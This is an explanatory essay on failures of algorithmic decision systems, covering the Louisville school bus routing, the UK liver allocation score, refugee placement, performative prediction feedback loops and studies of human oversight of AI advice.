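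Improvements over a well-run existing system are typically one or two per cent in live use. The ride-hailing company DiDi alternated every three hours between its old and new methods of assigning drivers, for two weeks in five cities, and found the new one raised drivers' income by 1.3 per cent. Meta's improved system for advertising bids gained less than 0.2 per cent, which the company could detect only because each of its tests covered about 50 billion advertisement views. A gain that small can be worth a great deal to a company of Meta's size, but a smaller firm might not be able to tell it from chance.

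Almost all the confirmed uses come from a few very large technology companies. These companies make the same kind of decision many times a day, record the results and have an older system to fall back on. Rawat found no confirmed use in healthcare, where organisations cannot cheaply or safely experiment on live decisions and often cannot assign those decisions at random.

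## What happens when the plan is for a school system or a transplant list?

A company that cools a data centre chooses its own objective and bears the consequences of its mistakes. In a school district or a national transplant service, the people who live with the plan rarely chose its objective, and they often disagree about what it should be. Some parents want teenagers to start school later so they can sleep, while others need an older child home early to look after a younger one.

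Optimisation cannot settle such a disagreement. In 2019 Dimitris Bertsimas, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and his team argued that an algorithm for choosing school start times would let Boston's leaders decide by "an objective standard agreed on by the community". Loller, O'Brien and Schreiner (2023) report in *The tech company touting its MIT connection that stranded Kentucky school kids* that Boston did not adopt the recommended times.

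A feasible and optimal plan is correct for its problem model, but it is acceptable only if the people it affects, or those who answer to them, would agree to it once they knew what it did. Aaron Schecter, who studies automation bias, gave Loller and colleagues the example of a long walk to a bus stop. The distance may be legal and the route "algorithmically correct", but parents would not want their children walking that far at six in the morning.

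### Louisville's school buses

Jefferson County Public Schools, which includes Louisville, Kentucky, has about 93,000 pupils. By August 2023 it had fewer than 600 bus drivers, though a few years earlier it had enough for 950 routes, according to WHAS11's *AlphaRoute, the consulting company JCPS used, says it did not use AI*. In June 2021 the district hired AlphaRoute, a company that Bertsimas co-founded, to redesign its start times and bus routes. Staggered start times reduce the number of drivers needed because a bus can take pupils to a school that starts at 7:40 and then make another run for one that starts at 8:40.

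The district also introduced a new system for choosing schools, and all three changes took effect on the same day. The school board approved the start times in March 2023. AlphaRoute did not deliver the final routes until around 17 July, according to Prismatic Services' *An Assessment of the Transportation Program and the Transportation Activities*, an audit the district commissioned.

School began on 9 August. Some children were never picked up that morning, and others did not get home until nearly 10 pm. The district cancelled classes for more than a week. Elementary and middle school pupils were due back on 18 August and high school pupils on 21 August.

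Much of what went wrong began with the problem model. When AlphaRoute sent the district a questionnaire about its objective and constraints, the district replied that it wanted greater efficiency to improve pupils' experience, including less crowded buses and shorter rides. In its note on this answer, AlphaRoute mentioned fewer buses and changes to start times, but not crowding or ride length.

The audit also compares the district's answers with the settings that AlphaRoute later recorded:

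| Setting | District's answer | AlphaRoute's later note |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each stop | "60?" seconds | 30 seconds |
| Extra time for each pupil | "10?" seconds | 5 seconds |
| Arrival before the first bell | "15-20?" minutes | 5 minutes |
| Longest ride | 60 minutes was once the target, but the shortage had extended it | 70 minutes, or 90 for magnet schools |

Magnet schools offer special programmes and draw pupils from a wide area, so their bus rides tend to be long.

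Suppose a bus makes 12 stops and collects 48 pupils. The stops take 20 minutes in total by the district's figures and 10 minutes by AlphaRoute's. If the district's figures are right, a bus scheduled using AlphaRoute's falls 10 minutes behind on each run. It reaches its first school 5 minutes after the bell instead of 5 minutes before. With no spare time between runs, it reaches its third school 25 minutes after the bell.

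Delays did build up in this way. Drivers had usually made two runs each morning and two each afternoon, but by January 2024 more than half of the afternoon buses (324 of 564) had to make at least four. The auditors asked principals how late their last morning bus arrived. That bus was more than 30 minutes late at 6 per cent of the schools with the earliest start times and at 39 per cent of those with the latest.

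The question marks suggest that whoever answered for the district did not know the real figures. AlphaRoute told WHAS11 that it had changed the settings at the district's direction.

Another setting allowed buses to drop pupils off up to 40 minutes before school or collect them up to 40 minutes after it ended. Some district staff thought they had allowed this only in exceptional cases, but such long waits were common in the final schedule. A human planner might understand that they were meant to be rare, but an optimisation system will use the full 40 minutes wherever that saves a bus, unless the problem model limits how often it may do so or penalises long waits.

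### Who was to blame?

The auditors blamed both the district and the company. According to Louisville Public Media's *Audit reveals JCPS botched transportation rollout*, they found that the district had:

- hired AlphaRoute without competing bids and never checked its references, although two Ohio cities had already had trouble with its work
- largely excluded its own transport department from the planning
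- ignored employees who warned about the routes.

The auditors also found that AlphaRoute had failed to collect the right information, delivered the routes late and left out thousands of pupils' stops, including those for almost two whole schools.

AlphaRoute disputes much of this. Its chief executive, John Hanlon, told Louisville Public Media that the company had built routes for every school and that fewer than 100 pupils lacked a morning or afternoon stop. He said that AlphaRoute had delivered what it intended as the final plan in May, but that the district then asked for another and did not send the data until mid-June. Tatia Prieto, the lead auditor, replied that the May files were incomplete and were meant to let staff review where stops were placed. Louisville Public Media's *JCPS busing contractor disputes audit findings in report sent to school board* (2024) gives both accounts.

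The two sides also disagree about roughly 5,000 stops that district staff added after AlphaRoute delivered the routes. AlphaRoute says the added stops harmed the plan, especially because staff did not properly adjust the timetable. The auditors say staff needed to add several thousand stops to repair the original plan. Even if the auditors are right, someone had to recalculate the times. At 30 seconds each, 5,000 stops add almost 42 hours of standing time across the fleet, not counting any extra driving.

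Hanlon also accused Prismatic of a conflict of interest, because it advises other districts on bus routes and start times. Prismatic replied that it sells neither algorithms nor routing software. Louisville Public Media reported in May 2024 that the district accepted nearly all of the auditors' recommendations but objected to how Prieto had presented them. The district's chief operations officer said Prieto's claim that it was short of only 17 drivers was "patently false". The superintendent, Marty Pollio, had taken responsibility soon after the first day.

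AlphaRoute says it used no artificial intelligence in its work for the district, although it had promoted its machine-learning technology to school districts. Whether it used AI makes little difference to the people who had to check the plan, because a classical routing algorithm also searches far more combinations than a person could review, and it will also build routes around a wrong loading time if given one.

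### Which check would have caught the failure?

At best, a certificate of optimality would have proved that no plan needed fewer buses if each stop took 30 seconds, so it would not have caught the problem.

A much simpler program could have compared the routes with the enrolment list to check that every pupil who needed a bus had one in both directions, and flagged buses without an afternoon schedule. The auditors report that staff and principals found both kinds of gap when the final routes arrived. An agreed automatic count could also have settled whether the plan left out fewer than 100 pupils or thousands. The district would have had to run the program again after adding the 5,000 stops, because the first check would not have caught errors introduced by those changes.

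The district could not have learned from the enrolment list that the loading times were too short. It needed drivers to time some real stops, or a trial at a few schools. It had planned to change the start times of a small number of schools in August 2022, but in spring 2022 it decided to change everything at once a year later. A trial would probably have given the district realistic loading times, though it might not have shown how delays build up across hundreds of buses.

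A trial would also have left most schools on the old timetable. When the software at a cooling plant fails, the old controller can take over within minutes. By July 2023 Louisville had no such fallback, because many pupils had new schools and the start times had changed.

About three weeks before term, people who knew the buses saw that the plan was bad and warned about it, but no one postponed it. The district cut bus transport to magnet schools for the next school year, although the auditors had warned that this would be inequitable.

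### How the UK decides who is offered a liver

The UK has too few donated livers for everyone who needs one. Until March 2018, the transplant centre nearest to the donor usually received the first offer, and its doctors chose a patient, generally the sickest one who was a suitable match. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs the system, then introduced the National Liver Offering Scheme. For most adults on the waiting list, a computer now ranks patients across the whole country by their Transplant Benefit Score:

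score = predicted survival with this liver − predicted survival without a transplant.

The patient with the highest score receives the offer, and if that patient declines, the offer goes to the patient with the next-highest score. The score uses 21 facts about the patient, such as age and type of disease, and 7 about the donor.

The UK's liver transplant matching algorithm calculates a patient's score with regression formulas rather than a modern AI model. Researchers fitted the formulas to the records of past patients to estimate how each factor affects survival. The formulas are still too complicated for a doctor or patient to work through mentally. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues describe a patient who discovered that her doctors could not override her score and that she had no way to appeal.

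The score does not govern every transplant. The most urgent patients take priority over those ranked by the score, and livers from donors whose hearts have stopped go to individual centres, which choose the patient themselves.

A single figure can make the scheme's effect on deaths look clearer than it is. In the years just before the scheme began, 10 to 11 per cent of patients died on the list or became too ill to stay on it within a year of joining. Since then, the share has ranged from 6 to 12 per cent, depending on the year, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*. Within two years of joining, the share was 12 to 14 per cent before the scheme began and 9 to 14 per cent afterwards. One-year survival after a transplant did not change significantly.

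Some years were clearly better than before, but this is a before-and-after comparison, and the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted transplants partway through. Narayanan and colleagues accept that the scheme saves more lives than the old system, but they suspect that some of the improvement came from sharing livers nationally, which began on the same day as the score. A holdout could have separated the two effects, for example by offering some livers nationally to the sickest patient instead of the one with the highest score. But this would have meant choosing at random which rule decided a patient's chance of a transplant.

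### Why older patients score higher

In 2024 researchers modelled the scores of 1,808 patients with chronic liver disease, using records from the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh and some synthetic data. Patients aged 60 and over were as ill as those aged 25 to 49 on UKELD, a British measure of liver disease severity based on blood tests, but the older patients' typical score was almost twice as high.

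| Median | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of disease (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The predictions for survival with a transplant are nearly equal because the formula looks only five years ahead, or about 1,826 days. It gives no credit for any life after that. The following invented example shows the effect:

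| | Patient aged 30 | Patient aged 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life without a transplant | 3 | 1 |
| Years of life with a transplant | 35 | 12 |
| Full gain | 32 | 11 |
| Gain within five years | 2 | 4 |

The younger patient would gain almost three times as many years, but the older one gets the liver. The designers chose a five-year period because they had no data for a longer one.

Narayanan and colleagues point out that the score therefore mostly measures how soon a patient would die without a transplant. An organisation can reasonably give livers to those in the most immediate danger, and Olive McGowan, the chief nurse at NHS Blood and Transplant, defended the scheme on these grounds in the BBC News article *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*. But NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* says the organisation also expected the scheme to increase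 the life-years gained from donated livers. A five-year limit is much better suited to helping the most urgent patients than to increasing life-years.

The prediction that younger patients can safely wait may also be wrong. The Edinburgh researchers warned that biases in the waiting-list data might make it less accurate, since past decisions about who received a liver also affected who died waiting. They found that an older patient could score high enough for a likely offer while still too well to meet the minimum criteria for a transplant, a UKELD of 49, whereas many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60. The American and Eurotransplant schemes they examined did not prioritise patients by age.

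Waiting times moved in the same direction. Before the scheme, patients aged 26 to 39 waited an average of 172 days, about 40 days longer than patients over 60. By 2023 the gap had grown to 156 days.

Some criticism was overstated. A liver specialist told the *Financial Times* that patients under 45 could never score high enough for priority, however ill they were. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score in three years, and another 285 through other routes. Younger patients do therefore receive livers through the score, but these figures don't establish that they have a fair chance of one.

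### Ten years from warning to redesign

In 2015, a patient group told the planners that a five-year limit would underestimate the benefit to younger patients. The planners kept the limit when they launched the scheme in 2018 and when they revised the score in 2022.

The 2022 revision dealt with a different problem. The original formulas predicted that a patient with liver cancer would live longer without a transplant than an otherwise identical patient without cancer. As a result, cancer patients rarely received livers through the score in its first three years. The error was hard to see in the formulas because the designers had fitted one set to cancer patients and another to everyone else. It became obvious when researchers entered the same patient with and without cancer, a consistency check like the dispatcher's two delivery rounds. The update took effect in October 2022, four and a half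 years after the launch. In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (March 2023), Attia, Rowe and Harrison called for greater transparency.

NHS Blood and Transplant corrected an ordinary software fault much faster. In September 2019 an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes accidentally changed which patients appeared on the liver list, and the organisation removed the change after eight days. In May 2023 it also stopped counting whether a patient was in hospital, which the revised formulas had done for patients without cancer.

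In April 2025 seven patient organisations responded jointly to an official review of the scheme (PSC Support, *NLOS Review*, 2025). They accepted that fewer people were dying on the waiting list, but one patient who had waited more than three years wrote, "I wasn't living; I was existing." The organisations asked for a review of the weight given to age, independent scrutiny of the formula, and a score that took account of patients' quality of life.

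The draft review accepted much of what they had asked for. According to PSC Support's September 2025 statement, *NLOS*, it recommended that the scheme stop using age as an unadjusted variable, adopt a simpler score based on need that includes measures such as quality of life, and introduce an appeals process immediately. PSC Support, which represents people with a chronic disease of the bile ducts, was alarmed that changes agreed earlier had not been made after more than five years.

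The committee had finished its review by December 2025, when Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. A new score will still have to favour some patients over others. Krishna Menon, then president of the British Transplantation Society, told BBC News that any adjustment to favour one group "will inevitably disadvantage another group".

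### Placing refugees where they may find work

Refugee placement is easier to evaluate than either of these cases, because officials can choose some placements at random and later count how many people have jobs. The software predicts each refugee's chance of finding work in each city, then looks for the placements that give the highest total of these chances without exceeding the number of places available.

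Suppose two refugees, Amina and Daniel, need homes, and two cities have one place each.

| Chance of finding work | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|
| Amina | 60% | 50% |
| Daniel | 55% | 20% |

Sending Amina to City A and Daniel to City B gives an expected 0.8 jobs. The opposite placement gives 1.05, so the software chooses it. Amina then goes to the city where her chances are worse, for Daniel's benefit. Many people would find this reasonable, but Amina did not agree to it. She may also care more about living near a cousin than about her chance of a job, and the objective does not include that.

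Studies have predicted large employment gains from such software, but Bastani and colleagues showed in a simulation that a standard evaluation method can produce similar estimates even when the true gain is zero. Randomised trials would give stronger evidence. Switzerland already distributes asylum seekers among its cantons largely at random, and in 2018 its migration authority announced a trial of algorithmic placement alongside the usual method. Such a trial can show whether more people find work under algorithmic placement, but not whether employment was the right objective.

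The American resettlement agency HIAS began using placement software in 2018 and lets its staff change the recommended placements. A caseworker who knows about Amina's cousin can therefore change Amina's placement, whereas a transplant doctor cannot change a patient's benefit score.

### Who noticed, and how soon

In Louisville, transport staff and principals recognised the problems as soon as they saw the routes, and everyone else learned of them 23 days later. The patient group noticed the liver scheme's age problem before the scheme began, but an official review recommended a change only a decade later. Bad bus routes leave children at the roadside on a particular day, but a patient who waits four months longer than someone older cannot tell from her own case that the formula is responsible.

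Overall results can also hide this kind of harm. A scheme could reduce total deaths on the waiting list while one age group waits longer, and officials who tracked only the total would call it a success. Officials have to break the results down by group, and the people who will live with the plan are well placed to suggest which groups to examine, even if they cannot follow the calculation.

Sarah Meredith, the patient whose case Narayanan and colleagues describe, was 31 and had been waiting for a liver since July 2021. When she asked the health service how the score worked, it repeatedly told her she would not understand. She then found an online calculator built by Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist, and his team. With it, she could see how strongly the score favoured older patients without having to understand the formulas. The 2025 draft review recommended that the redesigned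 scheme include its own calculator.

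## What happens when a system learns from the results of its own decisions?

Past decisions about who received a liver affected the patient records on which the UK's liver score is based. Many commercial systems go further by retraining on new results weekly or even daily. This creates a feedback loop, in which a system's decisions change the data it later learns from.

A system can improve by learning from the results of its own decisions. Google reported that its cooling controller saved more energy as it gained experience. *CORAL* (2026) describes an AI agent that adjusts the settings of a video recommendation service. The agent changes the settings at fixed intervals and leaves them alone in between, so that it can compare the results before and after each change. If the company is running a randomised test, the agent uses the effect measured in that test instead. It keeps the changes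 that helped and reverses the others, and preset limits stop it from changing too much at once.

This works because a bad setting produces bad figures. In other loops, a bad decision produces data that seem to confirm it.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a forecast performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In one of the paper's examples, a bank charges a loan applicant a higher interest rate because it judges that the applicant is likely to default, and the higher payments make default more likely.

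Suppose 10 per cent of a group of borrowers would default at the bank's standard rate. Each percentage point of forecast risk raises their interest enough to add half a point to the default rate, so

outcome = 10 + 0.5 × forecast.

The bank retrains its model every year by using the last outcome as the next forecast.

| Year | Forecast (%) | Borrowers who default (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 |
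| 2 | 15 | 17.5 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 18.75 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 19.375 |
| Long run | 20 | 20 |

The error halves every year. Once the forecast reaches 20 per cent, it is exactly right and retraining no longer changes it. Perdomo and colleagues call this a stable point. An auditor who compared the forecasts with the defaults would find nothing wrong. Yet if the bank had forecast zero and charged the standard rate, its forecast would have been wrong by 10 points, but only 10 per cent of borrowers would have defaulted, half as many. An accurate forecast is therefore not evidence that the forecast's influence was good.

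A stable point is not necessarily the best one. Perdomo and colleagues define the optimal model as the one with the smallest prediction error after people have reacted to it. By that definition, a forecast of 20 is optimal because any other forecast would be wrong. If the bank instead wants as few defaults as possible, the best forecast is zero.

An organisation can check for stability by retraining on its current data and seeing whether the model changes. Finding the best model is much harder because it requires comparing the results every possible model would produce, and data collected under one model generally do not reveal these, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, compare stable points to echo chambers, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs.

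If each point of forecast risk added 1.2 points to the default rate instead of 0.5, the forecasts would never settle. They would rise from 10 per cent to 22, 36.4, 53.7 and 74.4, and would soon pass 100 per cent, where the formula must break down. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that other learning methods can always find forecasts that match the outcomes they help to cause, provided those outcomes stay within fixed bounds. But Perdomo also shows that such forecasts can be useless for telling one person's outcome from another's.

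According to *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026), two retrainings are enough to measure the influence in a simple case like the bank's. The first retraining raised the forecast by 5 points and the second by 2.5, so the strength of the influence is 2.5/5, or 0.5. Subtracting half of the first forecast from the first outcome gives 15 − 5 = 10, which is what the outcome would be without the bank's influence. The bank can calculate this without ever trying a forecast of zero. The calculation fails if something else, such as the economy, changed in the meantime.

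### Accurate predictions that harm patients

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, give a hypothetical example from cancer care. A hospital wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer because of the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour has grown, then treats only the patients with the best predicted survival, whose tumours grow slowly.

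However, fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now turns away the patients who would benefit most. Those patients die sooner, as the model predicted, and the model separates long survivors from short survivors better than before. A hospital that monitored only the model's accuracy would think the model was a success.

If a model identifies patients at high risk of a heart attack and doctors then treat them effectively, fewer of them have heart attacks, so the model looks less accurate. The hospital might then withdraw a model that was saving lives.

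Retraining can make the harm worse. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* illustrates this with a patient who has severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. A model gives the patient a 9 per cent chance of survival. The hospital offers a blood-oxygenating machine only to patients whose predicted chance is at least 10 per cent, so the patient goes without it and dies. When the hospital retrains the model on deaths like this one, the predicted survival of similar patients falls further.

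### How an airline can learn to sell too cheaply

An airline sells the same seats at different prices. Many customers who need cheap tickets book early, so the airline must decide how many seats to hold back for people who will pay full fare later. This number is called the protection level. Under a standard rule, if a cheap ticket costs 70 per cent of the full fare, the airline holds back a seat only if it has at least a 70 per cent chance of selling it at full fare.

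The rule needs an estimate of full-fare demand, which the airline takes from past full-fare sales. But some travellers who would pay full fare buy a cheap ticket if they can get one. Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2006), in *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*, analyse the resulting loop:

1. The airline leaves too many cheap seats on sale.
2. Flexible travellers buy them, so the airline sells fewer full-fare tickets.
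3. The airline interprets the lower sales as low demand for full-fare tickets.
4. It protects fewer seats on the next flight, which leaves even more cheap seats on sale.

An earlier conference paper of the same title, by Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004), works through an example with 100 seats. On average, 50 travellers arrive who will buy only cheap tickets, then 50 who will buy either, then 50 who will buy only full-fare tickets. A full-fare ticket costs 1 and a cheap one 0.7. If exactly the average number of each group arrives, the results are:

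| Seats protected | Cheap tickets sold | Full-fare tickets sold | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 5 | 95 | 98.5 |
| 70 | 30 | 70 | 91 |
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 70 |

The best protection level is 95. The airline's model leaves out the flexible travellers and gives a level of 70, which is a moderate mistake. But when the airline keeps updating the level from its sales, the level drifts down to the worst possible value. This happened in all ten simulated sequences that Kleywegt and colleagues show, each of which started with every seat protected. The airline would have earned more by keeping the level at 70 and ignoring its sales figures.

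The updates move in only one direction because full-fare sales usually can't exceed the number of protected seats. If the airline protects 70 seats and sells them all, it cannot tell from its sales that 100 people wanted them. The airline could still have a valid certificate of optimality for every flight, since each protection level would be optimal for the estimated demand.

This evidence comes from mathematics and simulation, not an airline's accounts, though Kleywegt and colleagues say some people in the industry already knew of the effect.

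### Why patrols find crime where they are sent

Some police forces use software to predict where crime will happen and send patrols there. The patrols record the crimes they discover, and the software learns from those records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this process with one officer, two areas and an urn of coloured balls.

An urn contains red balls for area A and black balls for area B. Each day, a ball drawn at random determines which area the officer visits, and then goes back in the urn. The officer can discover crime only in that area that day. If the officer discovers a crime, another ball of the same colour is added, which makes the officer more likely to return there.

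If both areas have the same crime rate, this process never reveals it. The long-run split of patrols depends on the first records and on luck. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run split is equally likely.

A predictive policing system allocates patrols between two areas, A and B, using the crimes that earlier patrols recorded. If a visit to A has a 10 per cent chance of finding a crime and a visit to B an 11 per cent chance, B eventually gets all the patrols. With equal patrols, B produces 11 records for every 10 from A, so the system shifts patrols slightly towards B. B then produces a larger share of the records, and its share of patrols keeps growing. Ensign and colleagues argue that patrols should match each area's share of crime, which would give B about 52 per cent.

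The researchers also simulated two areas of Oakland, California, using past police records and estimates of drug use. The area with more drug use should have received 56.7 per cent of the patrols but ended up with all of them. Adding crimes reported by residents, which don't depend on where police patrol, reduced the error but did not eliminate it.

Their correction is to discard recorded crimes from each area in proportion to its share of police visits. Suppose the officer spends 900 days in A and 100 in B, and finds a crime on one day in five in each. That gives 180 records from A and 20 from B. The police discard 90 per cent of A's records and 10 per cent of B's, which leaves 18 from each. The records now correctly show that the two areas are equally dangerous.

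In the simulations, the corrected urn settled close to the right split. After the correction, the results from PredPol, a commercial prediction program, were still noisy but varied around the right split. In the example above, the police throw away 164 of their 200 records. They could instead keep every record and give less weight to those from heavily patrolled areas, but the estimate for B would still rest on only 100 visits.

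The correction assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go. If they record minor offences in one area and ignore them in another, the correction will not remove that bias.

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore. Predictive software was fairer and more accurate on average than the older practice of sending patrols to past crime hot spots. Both methods produced feedback loops, but bias grew faster with the predictive software, so it might do worse over a longer period. In some cases the bias led to too many patrols in White neighbourhoods, unlike in earlier studies.

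There is less evidence from real patrols. Semsar and colleagues describe a randomised trial in Los Angeles that found no significant racial differences in arrests between days when an algorithm chose the patrol areas and days when analysts did. The trial did not examine whether patrols became more concentrated after long use, as the urn model predicts.

### Trying options that look worse

An organisation can break a loop by exploring, which means sometimes choosing an option that looks worse in order to learn about it. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) used one large company's records of job applicants to compare the company's recruiters with two algorithms for choosing whom to interview. One algorithm picked the applicants with the best predicted chance of being hired. The other also favoured applicants whose chances were more uncertain, so it might prefer someone with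 a chance somewhere between 10 and 30 per cent to someone with a chance of almost certainly 22 per cent.

| | Recruiters | Algorithm without exploration | Algorithm with exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewed applicants whom the company hires | 10% | 32% | 27% |
| Interviewed applicants who are Black or Hispanic | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |

Exploration reduced hires per interview by 5 percentage points, but it gave many more chances to groups the company had little data on. These are estimates from past records, because the company did not use either algorithm to choose interviewees. The researchers had to infer how applicants who never got an interview would have done.

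The best measurements from live systems come from recommendation platforms, where popular items get shown more and so become more popular. In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment on a Google short-video platform that reserved some places for new or little-watched videos. They divided the videos as well as the users, because an ordinary randomised test would have missed much of the benefit when videos discovered by one group of users became popular with the other group too. With the reserved places, about 50 per cent more videos reached a large audience within three months.

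The immediate loss from exploration can be small. *Online Matching* (2023) reports that user engagement fell by 0.05 per cent in a test of exploration on new videos. *PinEqualizer* (Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest, an image-sharing service, has developed since 2024. Pinterest compares users who see new content with a long-term holdout group that sees only older content. It removes some of the first group's content at random so that both groups have the same amount to choose from. The company reports that the gain in user retention outweighed the short-term loss from exploration.

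This is fairly strong evidence that exploration can be worthwhile on such platforms, although the companies measured their own systems. It is little help in judging exploration in policing or medicine, where exploration risks much greater harm than a dull video. To learn how patients with a 9 per cent chance of survival do on the oxygenating machine, a hospital would have to give it to some of them, perhaps instead of patients with better prospects.

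### Holdouts, better records and slower retraining

The bank could discover its own influence with a holdout, a random group of borrowers who all pay the standard rate whatever their forecasts. About 10 per cent of them would default. But the bank would be lending to some risky borrowers at a rate that doesn't cover the risk.

Holdouts can mislead when the old and new systems learn from the same data. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (Zheng and Zhao, 2025) describes this problem at Roblox, a gaming platform. A new system that serves a few per cent of users must learn mostly from data shaped by the old one, and creators have little reason to adapt to the new system. In tests, a new design for the pictures that advertise games and other content showed no clear benefit, but results improved after its launch. The paper gives no figures, and other changes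 could explain the improvement. Training each system only on its own users' data would make the comparison fairer, but it can be too expensive.

Keeping better records is often a less expensive way to learn what a system's decisions caused. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) proposes storing the options a system might have shown and the probability of each. Analysts can then use those probabilities to weight the results, as researchers can when refugees are placed at random. This doesn't work for a solver that always returns the same route, because its results provide no evidence about the other routes.

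The airline would also need to record which fares were on sale when each customer booked, and sometimes vary those fares. Kleywegt and colleagues show that counting the full-fare customers it turned away is not enough, because the count still misses flexible travellers who have already bought cheap tickets. *Optimizing Revenue Maximization and Demand Learning in Airline Revenue Management* (2022) finds that deliberate price experiments can earn more over a long period than always charging what seems to be the best price.

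Retraining more slowly gives people time to notice a problem, but it also keeps an outdated model in use for longer. It does not always stop the forecasts from escalating. If the bank with the 1.2-point influence moves its forecast only halfway towards each new outcome, the forecasts run 10, 16 and 22.6 instead of 10, 22 and 36.4, but they still grow without limit.

Smaller steps work better when a forecast tends to make itself wrong, as when drivers avoid a road because an app predicts delays there. Suppose the delay in minutes is 22 − 1.2 × forecast, and the first forecast is 5. Full retraining, which sets each new forecast to the last delay, gives 16, 2.8 and 18.6, which swing further each time. Moving only halfway to the last delay gives 10.5, 9.95 and 10.005, which quickly settle at the correct value of 10.

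Hardt proves that when a forecast reinforces itself, shrinking every new forecast by a large enough factor makes the forecasts settle over repeated retraining. If the bank halves each observed default rate before using it as the next forecast, its forecasts approach 12.5 per cent. But 25 per cent of its borrowers then default, so the forecasts settle at half the true rate.

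## Do people who review or override the machine improve its decisions?

A loan officer who corrected the bank's forecasts before they affected anyone's interest rate could keep errors out of the next year's training data, but only if her corrections were more accurate than the forecasts. Researchers can test whether people improve on a machine by giving them problems with known answers and controlling how often the machine is wrong.

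In November 2026, *npj Digital Medicine* published a randomised trial in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with help from an AI. The researchers lowered the AI's reliability in steps, from 90 per cent to 60, then 50, then zero. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) reports that the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 per cent to about 58.

In the final step the AI was always wrong. The physicians went against it in more than half of the cases, yet few of them seem to have realised that the system had failed. Only 12.5 per cent (6 of the 48) mentioned without prompting that it had got worse, and 37.5 per cent (18) said so when the researchers asked.

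The trial tested a single skill in a laboratory, and 38 per cent of the participants were still in training. The researchers also deliberately mismatched the sounds and visual cues in the final step, which may itself have made the task harder. Neely notes that most real failures are less abrupt, but a gradual decline would probably be even harder to notice.

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

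Some of the physicians had to form their own view before they saw the AI's answer. This is an example of cognitive forcing, a step added to make people think at the moment of decision. It did not improve their performance, as they got 52 per cent right in the final step, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the AI's answer first.

Earlier experiments had favoured having people judge before they saw the machine's advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI made suggestions, some of them wrong. Some participants had to answer before seeing the suggestion and could then revise their answer. Others had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion or click a button to see it. Taken together, these designs made people less likely to follow wrong advice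 than showing them the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Participants still followed some bad suggestions where they would have done better alone. They also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best.

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which people judged defendants from witness statements. In the first, 150 participants judged three cases, and the AI was right about the first two and wrong about the third. Wrong advice misled people more when they saw it before giving their own verdict. Some of this difference is due to the design, because the other group gave a verdict before the advice could influence it. But the paper also describes an experiment by Green and Chen in which people predicted whether defendants would miss their court date or be arrested again. Those who made a prediction,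 saw the algorithm's and then predicted again were the most accurate.

The physicians' result may differ partly by chance, since each group had only 24 people if the two groups were equal in size. It may also differ because the witness statements pointed clearly to the correct verdict, so a first opinion was usually right. By contrast, a physician who hears an ambiguous heart sound may commit early to a wrong diagnosis and then defend it.

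A first attempt by the reviewer is even less useful with optimised plans, because the dispatcher's own 20-stop route would be a poor standard for judging the software's. She might do better to write down what she expects of any good plan, such as reaching the pharmacy before noon and avoiding the market on Fridays, before opening the computed route.

### When the pair does worse than the machine alone

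*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest summary of this research. It covers 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023, before today's AI models. The paper compares how well people did when working with an AI to how well the people or the AI did alone, whichever was better, and measures the difference in standard deviations to combine results from different tasks.

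| Experiments | Effect of combining human and AI |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| The human was better alone | +0.46 |
| The AI was better alone | −0.54 |

People with an AI did clearly better than people without one (+0.64), but on average the combination did worse than the stronger of the two working alone. Compared with the stronger of the two, the combination did worse at choosing among fixed options (−0.27) and better at creating something, such as a text or an image (+0.19), though that gain could be due to chance.

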